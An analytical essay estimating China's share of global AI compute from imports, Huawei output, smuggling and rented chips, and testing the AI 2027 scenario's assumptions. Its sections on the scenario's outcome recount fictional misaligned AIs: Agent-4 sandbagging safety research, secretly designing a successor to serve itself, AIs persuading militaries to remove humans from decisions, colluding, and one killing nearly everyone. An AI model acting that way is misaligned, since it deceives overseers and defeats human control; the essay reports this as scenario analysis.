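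Shares in H100e also don't show differences in chip quality. The three million or so chips that China adds in the year to mid-2026 are worth only 1.5 million H100e, or half an H100 each on average. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that using more and weaker chips strains the connections between them. DeepCent also has to combine several makes of chip, and those not made by Nvidia can't run CUDA, the software on which most AI code depends. Its training runs are therefore slower and fail more often than OpenBrain's. In the story, the stolen Agent-2 fixes most of this within a month or two, after which the Chinese project uses its hardware almost as well as the Americans do. This is a strong assumption, because Agent-2 can't yet replace OpenBrain's own engineers.

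The AI Futures Project regards the speed of the merger as an assumption in China's favour. In the scenario, China begins to merge its compute in 2026 and nearly finishes by 2027, while the United States hardly merges at all. Relaxing either assumption widens the American lead. There is reason to doubt that China would start so soon. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming to achieve AGI. If China never merged its projects, and its largest lab had the same share of China's compute as OpenBrain has of America's, that lab would hold 3 or 4 percent of the world's compute in 2027.

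## How much AI compute China has had since the forecast

Huawei announced the CloudMatrix 384 in April 2025, a week after *AI 2027* came out. The system connects 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips tightly enough for them to share memory and work on one model together. Connecting chips this way helps run large reasoning models at high speed, and until then Nvidia's 72-chip system was almost the only one of its kind. Some readers thought the announcement exposed a gap in *AI 2027*, since Dean's forecast of chip production doesn't model what Chinese factories could make.

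A member of the team replied that the forecast counted China's own chips as well as smuggled and legally imported ones, and still put China far behind in 2027. The CloudMatrix was about half as cost-efficient as what American companies could buy, and those companies were spending four or five times as much as Chinese ones.

The critics were right that Kokotajlo and Lifland have no model behind the two million Ascend chips in their total for mid-2026. But the CloudMatrix was weak evidence that China could make its own chips, because Huawei had obtained the logic dies from TSMC through intermediaries and had imported the memory. Huawei reportedly had enough parts for about 1.1 million 910Cs, or some 840,000 H100 equivalents, and no sure way to get more.

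Huawei's system also makes up for weak chips by using more of them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* puts its performance at roughly 300 petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second) and its power draw at nearly four times that of Nvidia's comparable system. Nvidia's system has 72 chips and delivers about 160 petaflops, based on the per-chip specifications in Blablová and Rahman (2025), *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei's system therefore uses about twice as much electricity for the same computation.

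In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project estimates that Huawei needs about twice the wafer area and twice the memory area to match Nvidia's system, which perhaps doubles the manufacturing cost. It expects Huawei's disadvantage to grow if the company has to rely on Chinese wafers and memory. The team member who answered the critics conceded that China had a very serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, once it had mastered the most advanced lithography and power shortages had begun to slow American companies.

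### Where the 15 percent came from

*Why America Wins* assigns 75% of the world's advanced AI chips to the United States, 15% to China and 10% to everyone else. As outside support for this split, the AI Futures Project cites the dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers used in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

A dataset of supercomputers misses chips in small installations and in large clusters that nobody has disclosed or discovered. China has reasons to keep clusters secret, and *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that China could hide a large cluster's electricity use inside an aluminium smelter's. American cloud companies also keep much of their hardware private, so it is hard to say which country the dataset undercounts more. The dataset assigns clusters to countries by location, so a cluster in Malaysia counts as Malaysian even if a Chinese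 company rents all of it.

The 15 percent is therefore decent evidence about where the big known machines stood, and weaker evidence about who held the world's chips.

### From 5 percent to 15

Epoch AI's figure of just over 5 percent for the end of 2025 comes from chip sales instead. It includes the Nvidia and AMD chips that mainland Chinese customers bought legally, plus Huawei's Ascends. By that count, all of China has less compute than any one of the biggest American cloud companies, and Epoch AI finds that China's share has fallen over time. The count leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips, and chips from every Chinese maker except Huawei.

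ChinaTalk has estimated all the missing figures and used Epoch's data for the rest. Epoch has since made its own estimate of smuggling. The table adds up the figures and compares them with the 20 million H100e that manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. It shows both smuggling estimates where they differ.

| Source of China's compute | H100e | Running total | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
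| Legal imports from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 0.46 million | 2.3% |
| Huawei | 700,000 | 1.16 million | 5.8% |
| Nine smaller Chinese chipmakers | 200,000 | 1.37 million | 6.8% |
| Smuggled chips | 450,000–660,000 | 1.8–2.0 million | 9–10% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 2.8–3.1 million | 14–15% |

China had roughly 5 percent of the world's compute counting only recorded purchases, 10 percent counting all the chips in the country, and 15 percent counting everything its companies could use. The higher figures are much less certain than they look in the table. ChinaTalk's 90 percent range for the total is 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, or 9 to 24 percent of the world's stock.

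The figures for legal imports and Huawei's sales are the most reliable, since they come mostly from company reports. Among the smaller makers, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head is the largest. It has sold about 470,000 chips, but they are weak and together equal only 70,500 H100e.

Smuggling is harder to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it with two simulations. The first covers the export side, where indictments and press investigations describe about 280,000 H100e that went missing or that dealers allegedly diverted. Half of this comes from one case, in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. Epoch guesses that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, allows for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, and gets about 530,000 H100e. The second simulation multiplies the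 number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles, adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, and gets about 700,000. Averaging the two simulations gives 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Estimates of smuggled compute depend mainly on the detection rate, which is based on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators catch 80 percent of smuggling, the public cases account for most of it. If they catch 10 percent, smugglers may have supplied more of China's compute than legal sellers and Chinese factories combined.

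ChinaTalk's lower figure, 452,000, comes from a similar model that builds on an estimate for 2024 by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). It is lower mostly because Epoch assumes that more of the smuggled chips were Nvidia's newest. Trade records provide some independent support for these estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e through that route alone.

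Rented compute is the largest and least certain part. ChinaTalk's range is 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e, and much of it depends on a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 are commercially available, so ChinaTalk's central figure would mean Chinese customers rent about 11 percent of that.

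ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between countries. A reader replied that Chinese rules against exporting user data are probably the bigger obstacle. That seems more plausible, since a lab can run a whole training job inside one foreign data centre.

### Checks on the total

ChinaTalk published a second estimate, based on demand. It puts the compute needed to train and serve China's models at a minimum of about 558,000 H100e and assumes that the whole fleet is busy 20 percent of the time. That gives 2.8 million H100e, the same as the supply count. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 20 percent comes from conversations with people in the industry. Assuming 30 percent would give 1.9 million, and 15 percent would give 3.7 million.

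The same reader cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. If the speaker meant 16-bit operations, as seems likely, this equals about 1.6 million H100e, or 8 percent of the world's stock. That figure is between the counts with and without smuggled chips.

Raw chip counts give China a much higher share. CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, nearly a quarter of the two countries' total. But China's count included 1.9 million H20s and similar models, and an H20 counts as about 0.15 H100e. The projection also assumed more H20s than Nvidia was allowed to deliver before the ban.

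These counts fit *AI 2027* fairly well up to the end of 2025. Dean's figure of 13 or 14 percent, which includes chips used abroad, is close to the table's 14 or 15 percent. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures for chips inside China imply about 2.25 million H100e at the end of 2025. The table's estimates are 10 to 20 percent lower, at 1.8 to 2.0 million.

### What China was expected to add in 2026

The gap looks much wider in 2026. Grunewald forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents during the year, with a 90 percent interval of 150,000 to 600,000. Nvidia's B300, a later version of the B200, performs 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for the H100, so his forecast equals about 810,000 H100e, with an interval of 380,000 to 1.5 million. *AI 2027*'s figure of 1.5 million, for the year to mid-2026, is at the top of that interval. Neither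 figure includes rentals.

| Source | *AI 2027*, year to mid-2026 (H100e) | Grunewald, calendar 2026 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 250,000 | 490,000 |
| Huawei | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| Smuggled chips (for Grunewald, also Ascends made illegally abroad) | 450,000 | 120,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | 810,000 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland expected Huawei to supply more than half of the new compute, while Grunewald expected Nvidia to supply most of it legally. Huawei's output up to then suggests that Kokotajlo and Lifland were too optimistic about Huawei. Blablová and Rahman report that Huawei was aiming for 400,000 Ascend 910s in 2025, and ChinaTalk counts only 650,000 910Cs since production began. Even if the two million chips in *AI 2027* are dies, enough for one million 910Cs, that is far more than Huawei seems to have made.

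Manufacturers worldwide will probably sell 25 to 33 million H100e in 2026. Grunewald's central estimate gives China about 3 percent of that, compared with about 10 percent in *AI 2027*. The campus Oracle has been building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, will hold more than 300,000 B300-equivalents, nearly as much compute as Grunewald expected all of China to acquire in 2026. IFP, another American think tank, reached a similar ratio, estimating that the United States would gain 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if there were no chip exports and no smuggling.

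If Grunewald is right, China will have 2.6 to 2.8 million H100e inside the country at the end of 2026, or 5 to 6 percent of the world's stock. In *AI 2027*, China passes 3 million in mid-2026 and reaches 5 million by February 2027.

### The H200s that stopped in Hong Kong

The largest item in Grunewald's forecast depended on decisions by two governments. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100 and has faster memory. In January the Commerce Department began to consider applications case by case, under conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia shipped to American customers for domestic use, an independent laboratory had to test the chips in the United States, and the chips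 faced a 25 percent tariff as they passed through the country.

This could have greatly changed China's position. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Reuters reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had approval to buy more than 400,000, according to Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips*.

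Few of the chips reached China. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports so far were "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. Each was allowed up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

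By November the main obstacle to importing H200s was Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong without import approval, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, and several large internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000. Nvidia then stopped shipping. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in its third quarter and expects no more sales. At $20,000 a chip, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would cost $12 billion, five times that amount, so either Nvidia has not yet booked most of them as sales or they got there some other way.

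If no more than 100,000 H200s reach the mainland in 2026 and the rest of Grunewald's forecast holds, China will add about 420,000 H100e inside the country, near the bottom of his interval. Releasing the Hong Kong stockpile would more than double that amount.

Another large order could matter as much. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker card that complies with the export rules, for over $35 billion at list prices. If each card is equivalent to an H20, the order comes to about 450,000 H100e, though Dean would not count chips that weak.

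### Huawei and the memory shortage

Grunewald's figure of 200,000 H100e for Huawei may be low. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026. That would be 285,000 H100e at the price and performance of the older Ascend 910B (about $16,000 for 0.38 H100e), and newer chips should give more compute per dollar. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output in 2026 at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. If Nvidia still makes about 60 percent of the world's AI compute, Huawei's output would be at most 600,000 to 800,000 H100e, so Kokotajlo and Lifland's 800,000 would require Huawei to reach the top of that range.

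Huawei's bottleneck has moved from logic dies to memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) predicted that the stock of TSMC dies would run out within nine months but that SMIC could take over. It estimated that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for more than a million dies, and that SMIC would have at least twice that capacity by the end of the year.

High-bandwidth memory is the harder problem. China had relied on foreign suppliers for it, and its own producer, CXMT, is only beginning to make it in quantity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's compute output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it uses only Chinese memory. Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times, which would cancel most of Huawei's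 gain. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, it would make only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

*AI 2027* assumed that China could hold its share of AI compute through smuggling and domestic production. This assumption looks too generous for chips located in China, but the share is more likely to hold up if compute that China rents abroad is included.

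### Rented chips and the November rule

ByteDance's largest cluster with Oracle was due to reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents in the summer of 2026. That is about 630,000 H100e, more than three-quarters of what Grunewald expected China to acquire at home that year. American export rules generally allowed such arrangements until November.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip controls by renting remote access to chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to a company headquartered in China, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An H100 scores about 15,800 on that measure, so the limit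 is about 760 H100s, less than a hundredth of a large training cluster. The rule took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that it also requires licences for most shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. American-owned buyers in those countries can qualify for an exemption.

A data centre that starts renting its existing chips to a Chinese company also needs permission. The rule's effect on contracts already running is less clear, and those contracts matter most for China's share in 2027. If the rule only blocks new rentals, the roughly one million H100e that Chinese companies were renting at the end of 2025 would be about 1 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2027. China would therefore have trouble staying near 13 percent without renting much more.

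### The Europe 2031 forecast

A later scenario, Europe 2031, builds on Dean's numbers and still expects China's share to rise. It projects about 370 gigawatts of AI compute worldwide in 2031 and gives China around 15 percent, the United States a little under 70, Europe slightly above 5 and everyone else about 11. It says its figure for China follows forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project. In an alternative future where Europe builds aggressively and triples its share to 15 percent, the United States loses about 9 percentage points and China only 1.5, because China is moving to its own chips anyway.

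These shares are in gigawatts, and China's share is now about twice as large in gigawatts as in H100e. If Chinese chips stay as far behind in efficiency as they are now, 15 percent of the power in 2031 would be about 7 percent of the computation. In H100e, the forecast would therefore be less than half the 15 percent in *Why America Wins*.

### Has China merged its compute?

In *AI 2027*, China's AI companies begin pooling their work in mid-2026, and more than 80 percent of the country's new chips go to a single site from then on. The actual chip deliveries of 2026 have gone to separate companies. Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could each apply for limited numbers of H200s, according to a July report in The Information cited by CNA. The companies that received chips got about 10,000 each, and the big three placed their own orders for Nvidia's weaker cards.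 Beijing is willing to decide who gets which chips, but it has used that power to push companies towards Chinese processors, especially for running finished models.

The closest thing to a national pool is the National Unified Computing Power Network, which China launched in 2022 and which CSIS calls the country's most ambitious attempt to centralise compute. It aimed for 300 exaflops by 2025, with 60 percent in designated hubs. CSIS converts the 300 exaflops to only about 75,000 H100s. CSIS also compares the network to an electrical grid, which serves many customers, whereas the site in *AI 2027* serves one project.

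Chinese compute was very scattered when the forecast came out. Blablová and Rahman describe dozens of developers competing in what Chinese state media called the "Hundred Model War". They calculate that all of Huawei's chips together could in theory perform 10^28 operations in a year, enough for the kind of training run OpenBrain can do in late 2025, but no single lab had more than a fraction of the chips.

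CSIS expected China to concentrate its chips in clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one lab could keep up with the Americans. It also expected China to hide the effort, and warned that the United States might learn of major Chinese advances one or two years late. A secret project of moderate size is therefore possible, but one as large as the project in *AI 2027* would be harder to hide, because it would take most of the new chips away from companies that were still ordering their own in the autumn of 2026.

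## How the outcome of AI 2027 depends on the shares

In August 2027 of *AI 2027*, the American government recognizes that it is in an AI race with China. DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's compute, with 10 percent of the world's total compared to OpenBrain's 20 percent. All the American companies together have 70 percent. DeepCent is two months behind, and its research moves at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. Its AI systems speed up its work on algorithms tenfold, compared to 25-fold at OpenBrain.

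These figures mostly agree. OpenBrain's multiplier was 10 in June, so DeepCent, which reaches 10 in August, is two months behind, and 10 is a little under half of OpenBrain's 25. But the multiplier compares a project with its own speed without AI, and DeepCent, with half the chips, would probably be slower than OpenBrain even without AI. If so, half the pace overstates DeepCent's speed.

A two-month gap is large at this speed. With algorithmic progress sped up 10 to 25 times, OpenBrain makes 20 to 50 months of ordinary progress between June and August. American defence officials in the story wonder whether a six-month lead would be enough to leave an opponent "blind and defenseless".

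### The two-month gap as a reason not to stop

In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4, their newest model, is working against them. It does some safety research better when they add random noise to the model, as if it had been deliberately doing the work badly. Probes of its internal states also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover more than its tasks require. The safety team wants to stop using it and go back to the older Agent-3. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

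In October a joint committee of company and government representatives hears the same argument, that to pause and keep its lead, the United States would have to sabotage the Chinese project, probably by bombing data centres, or get a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme.

The argument depends on whether the repair would take longer than two months, which can be estimated from the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and trains Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read but which speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Safer-2, the first model with the goals its makers intended, arrives in January 2028 and is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. Making the AI safe therefore takes about three months, one month longer than OpenBrain's lead, and in December OpenBrain and DeepCent have models of similar ability. With a four-month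 lead, OpenBrain could have made its AI safe and stayed ahead, though nobody on the committee in October could have known how long it would take.

Both endings of AI 2027 start from the same compute shares, the same gap and the same evidence. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down, so two members' votes separate them. By November in the race ending, DeepCent has fallen three months behind, and China offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" A month earlier, the reason not to pause was that the lead was too short to risk. A larger share would give OpenBrain more room to pause, but nothing in the story suggests that its leaders would use it.

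### Giving OpenBrain its rivals' chips

The White House's plan to give OpenBrain its American rivals' data centres would raise the company's compute share from 20 to 50 percent. Dean forecasts that the leading company's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year, and at that rate an increase of this size would take nine months.

In the race ending, nobody carries out the plan. In the slowdown ending, the President does so in November 2027, after OpenBrain has given up most of its lead. He shuts down the AI projects of the five largest trailing American companies and has them sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders accept nominal payments, bring no lawsuits, and get seats in the merged project.

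The idea has some support in Washington. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a 2024 report in which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI, and mentions the Defense Production Act as a possible legal basis for putting all development under direct government control. But the plan relies on the rivals' cooperation. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that if the chief executives resisted, it would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". *AI 2027 Response*, a critique of the scenario, argues that companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta would remain significant players and that their political influence would complicate nationalisation.

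The timing also looks optimistic, since the President negotiates the deal and the compute changes hands in about a month. Anthropic and OpenAI own very little of the hardware they use, so in reality the government would have to take over rental contracts with Amazon, Google and others as well as the rivals' own buildings.

OpenBrain's lead in AI ability is much smaller than its lead in compute. In December it has five times DeepCent's compute, but their AIs are about equally capable. By February 2028 Safer-3 has a multiplier of 200 and DeepCent's model has 150, a lead of only a third. American cyberattacks also slow the Chinese project, by about 25 percent in December and 40 percent in February. OpenBrain's overall advantage is probably larger than a third, since the multiplier leaves out how much five times as many chips would help a project without AI assistance.

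The American lead also creates a risk of war. China fears that the lead will soon be insurmountable, wants both sides to slow down, and considers going to war if they don't. The American government does nothing in December, and in February the President chooses the strategy "We win, they lose" over a deal.

### What the shares change after the vote

In the race ending, the compute shares matter less once OpenBrain has Agent-5, which Agent-4 secretly designs to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 uses the Chinese threat to persuade the American military to take people out of its decision-making, and the Chinese AI makes the same case in Beijing. In 2029 the two systems agree to build a joint successor, Consensus-1, and both governments believe the agreement is a peace treaty. Consensus-1 inherits the goals of both AIs and kills nearly everyone in 2030.

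*AI 2027 Response* finds the bargain between the two misaligned AIs implausible because their power is so unequal. If Agent-5 were strong enough to ignore its rival, it would be in charge alone, and people would be no better off. If China had too few chips to pose a threat, Agent-5 would lose its best argument for persuading the generals, although most senior officials already trust it by then.

In the slowdown ending, the balance of power directly affects the outcome. In July 2028 DeepCent's misaligned AI secretly offers to betray China, and Safer-4 negotiates the terms. Because Safer-4 and its American partners are more powerful, they get the rights to most of the resources in space, and DeepCent's AI gets the rest. In exchange for a few percent more, DeepCent's AI will also let the Americans replace the Chinese government. Safer-4 reports the deal truthfully to the White House and serves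 its overseers, so a larger American share of power leaves more resources for people, or at least for the people who control Safer-4.

### Turning a ratio into months

How long a lead does a given ratio of compute buy? Suppose two projects have equally good algorithms and their compute grows by the same factor g each year, but the leader has r times as much. The follower reaches the leader's present compute after T years, where g^T = r. Solving for T and converting to months gives

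lag in months = 12 × ln(r) / ln(g)

If compute grows 3.4-fold a year, a twofold advantage equals about 7 months of growth and a fivefold advantage about 16. The table applies the formula to the story's shares and to some alternatives. The sixth column assumes slower growth of 2.25 times a year, which is Dean's rate for the whole world. The last column assumes that OpenBrain has taken its rivals' chips and holds a 50 percent share.

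| Case | OpenBrain's share | Leading Chinese project's share | Ratio | Lag at 3.4-fold growth | Lag at 2.25-fold growth | Lag if OpenBrain has 50% (3.4-fold growth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The story, August 2027 | 20% | 10% | 2 | 7 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| Smaller American leader | 15% | 10% | 1.5 | 4 months | 6 months | 16 months |
| China has 5 percent, all merged | 20% | 5% | 4 | 14 months | 21 months | 23 months |
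| China has 10 percent, not merged | 20% | 3% | 7 | 19 months | 29 months | 28 months |
| Equal shares | 20% | 20% | 1 | none | none | 9 months |

The unmerged case assumes that China's largest lab has two-sevenths of China's compute, the same fraction that OpenBrain has of America's. Merging helps China more than doubling its chips would. China would be 19 months behind with 10 percent spread among many labs, but 14 months behind with a merged 5 percent.

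The two-month lag in the story is much shorter than the seven months the formula gives, partly because the formula holds algorithms fixed. Better algorithms let the follower match the leader's present models with fewer chips than the leader needed. *AI 2027* attributes about half of recent AI progress to algorithms. If China copied every improvement immediately, the seven months would shrink to about three and a half at the ordinary rate of progress, and to about eight days when algorithms improve 25 times as fast.

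China can't copy that fast in the story, but it steals a lot. It takes Agent-2 in February 2027, and it learns the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 before the Americans catch its last spy in August. The theft of Agent-2 can account for the two-month gap almost by itself. Suppose it puts DeepCent level with OpenBrain at the start of February, and DeepCent then copies nothing more and does research at half OpenBrain's pace. OpenBrain's multiplier is 3 in January, 4 in March, 10 in June and 25 in August. If it rises smoothly between those dates, OpenBrain makes 46 months of ordinary algorithmic progress from February through July. DeepCent makes 23, which OpenBrain reached in early June.

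| DeepCent's pace relative to OpenBrain's | Progress from February to July (months at ordinary speed) | Lag at the end of July |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 46 | none |
| Two-thirds | 31 | 1.0 months |
| Half | 23 | 1.7 months |
| A quarter | 12 | 3.3 months |
| A seventh | 7 | 4.2 months |

These rows match the ratios in the first table if pace is proportional to compute. The shares matter much less under these figures. Halving China's compute, from 10 percent to 5, adds about a month and a half to the American lead instead of seven months. The lead would then be just over three months, about as long as OpenBrain needs to replace Agent-4 with an AI it can trust. No cut in China's compute could make the lead longer than six months by the end of July, because the two sides were level in February.

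Preventing the theft of Agent-2 would help the United States more than halving China's chips would. *AI 2027* puts DeepCent about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, before the theft. Without Agent-2, DeepCent would have entered 2027 with weaker AI researchers than OpenBrain as well as fewer chips.

The formula counts H100e without adjusting for how well the chips work together. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect this to be a problem for DeepCent's mixture of weaker chips until Agent-2 helps to fix it. The formula also assumes that both projects grow at the same rate. If OpenBrain grew 3.4-fold a year and DeepCent only 2.25-fold, the ratio between them would increase by about half every year.

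### Why a thousand times the talent gives 25 times the speed

The idea that half the chips means half the pace rests on the AI Futures Project's view that chips limit research even when labour is abundant. To estimate how fast AI could improve itself, the team imagines AI systems increasing the supply of research talent a thousandfold, with each AI researcher as productive as the best people in the field. It estimates that progress would speed up only 25-fold, because the researchers would soon have far more ideas than chips to test them on.

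In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027, equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Its algorithms improve only 4 times as fast as they would without AI, a multiplier of 4. In June it spends 25 percent of its compute on experiments and the multiplier is 10. By September it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 thinking at about 50 times human speed, and the multiplier is about 50. *AI 2027* explains in a note that going much above 25 requires better judgement than any person's about which experiments to run and what to learn from them. It calls these estimates "highly uncertain".

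With half the compute, DeepCent can run only half as many experiments and half as many AI researchers. If doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress, DeepCent moves at half the pace, as in the story. But teams working in parallel would duplicate some of each other's research. If ten teams do less than ten times the useful work of one, a project with half the chips would move at more than half the pace, and the American lead would be shorter.

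The AI Futures Project uses the same model to answer people who expect China to win through its larger pool of scientists. The project writes that even if China had two to four times the talent, the advantage "barely even registers" when a thousandfold increase gives 25 times the speed. That dismisses the advantage too quickly. Twenty-five is somewhat less than the square root of a thousand, and if the same relation held for small increases, two to four times the talent would give about 1.4 to 1.9 times the speed. That would make up for a good part of a twofold deficit in chips.

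The project also notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour, which suggests that OpenAI finds compute more important. This ratio fits the project's conclusion better than it fits its model. If each input contributed in proportion to what a company spends on it, four times as many researchers would speed up progress by only about a fifth. But a thousand times as many would speed it up less than threefold, whereas the model has a 25-fold speedup. Some of the difference must then come from the AI researchers being better than the people they replace, and the rest is hard to explain. The stronger reply to the talent argument is that human researchers matter little to either side once AI does nearly all the research.

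In the team's newer model, Lifland recalls, unlimited coding labour gives only about a 15-fold speed-up. That figure covers coding alone, so it isn't directly comparable with the 25, but it also suggests that research hits a limit that more labour can't remove.

### Assumptions that favour China, and a date that doesn't

The AI Futures Project calls its forecast of a modest American lead conservative because it assumes a quick merger in China, no merger in the United States, and continued poor enforcement of American chip controls.

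The first table shows roughly how much each assumption matters. If better enforcement left China with 5 percent, the lag would double from 7 to 14 months, and if China didn't merge its labs, the lag would be 19 months. If the United States centralised as well, it would be 16. Unlike in the story, China had not merged its labs by the autumn of 2026, when its companies were still buying their own chips. Compute inside China has also grown more slowly than Kokotajlo and Lifland expected.

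AI 2027 assumes, without listing it as an assumption, that a single company pulls far ahead of the others, which favours the United States. The real market in 2026 looks more like a race between two leaders. AI 2027 gives the American leader a compute share of 15 to 20 percent, and at 15 percent China's lag falls to 4 months. It also puts China 3 to 6 months behind through 2028 in its scenario, but the gap is two months when the committee has to decide about Agent-4.

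The date of the intelligence explosion (the period in which AI rapidly improves itself) may matter more than any of this. The AI Futures Project writes that if it comes in the 2030s instead of 2027 or 2028, China "will be in a strong position". By then China could be making large numbers of its own chips, and its advantage in electricity would start to matter. With weak enforcement, the project expects a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to nearly nothing by 2030. For a twofold advantage to disappear in three years, the compute of China's leading project would have to grow about 26 percent faster each year than OpenBrain's. With strong enforcement, the project expects the United States to have a large lead in 2027 and to keep it until 2035 or later.

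The project thinks a few hundred million dollars would be enough to secure this result. BIS, which enforces the controls, has a budget of about $200 million, and CNAS has recommended an extra $57 million for a chip registry, random inspections and better enforcement systems. More money could reduce smuggling, but it wouldn't prevent legal sales or offshore rentals, which depend on policy.

The team's forecasts have moved towards later dates, which favour China. In July 2025 the team pushed back its median date for a superhuman coder, an AI that can do all the programming of the best engineers at AI companies, by about a year and a half. A December 2025 note in *AI 2027* gives 2030 as Lifland's median at the time of publication, after he allowed for factors outside the model. If that median is right, the scenario's shares are for the wrong years, and the two countries' compute should be compared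 in the early 2030s instead.

### Taiwan, and a slower buildout

China could also reduce the American advantage by blockading or invading Taiwan, since in the story TSMC makes more than 80 percent of American AI chips. Chinese leaders discuss both options in mid-2026, and hawks urge action again in August 2027, but China does neither. A reader of the AI Futures Project's article was surprised that it didn't consider an invasion in 2025 or 2026, after which "all bets would be off".

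A blockade in August 2027 would come too late to change the race much. By Dean's figures, OpenBrain has about 12 million H100e that summer and DeepCent about 6 million. Both would keep those chips, which would be enough for the next few months of research. OpenBrain would miss out on about 8 million more that it was due to get by December, and DeepCent on about 5 million, so the ratio would stay near two to one.

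An invasion of Taiwan in 2026 would have a much larger effect. If the world lost four-fifths of the 60 million H100e that Dean expects it to make in 2027, its stock would reach only about 52 million instead of 100 million. At that growth rate, a twofold advantage in compute amounts to a lead of more than two and a half years. China would lose chips too, because much of its supply also comes from Taiwan, whether in smuggled Nvidia chips or in Huawei's own. But an invasion would probably delay the AI breakthrough, and it would help China mainly by giving it that extra time to build its own chip factories.

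A slower buildout without a war would make the same compute ratio equal to a longer lead in months, as the table shows, but it could also shrink OpenBrain's advantage. That advantage is twofold only because OpenBrain's share has grown from about 9 percent in late 2025 to 20 percent. If its compute had grown no faster than the world's since then, it would still have 9 percent, and a merged China with 10 percent would be slightly ahead. The outcome therefore depends more on whether China merges as the leader's growth slows relative to the industry's.

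### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) also makes the result depend on chips. In the first of its two scenarios, the United States tightens its chip controls, stops Chinese labs from training models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), and speeds up the adoption of AI in democracies. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, the government leaves the loopholes open, and Chinese labs use American chips to come close to the frontier or overtake it.

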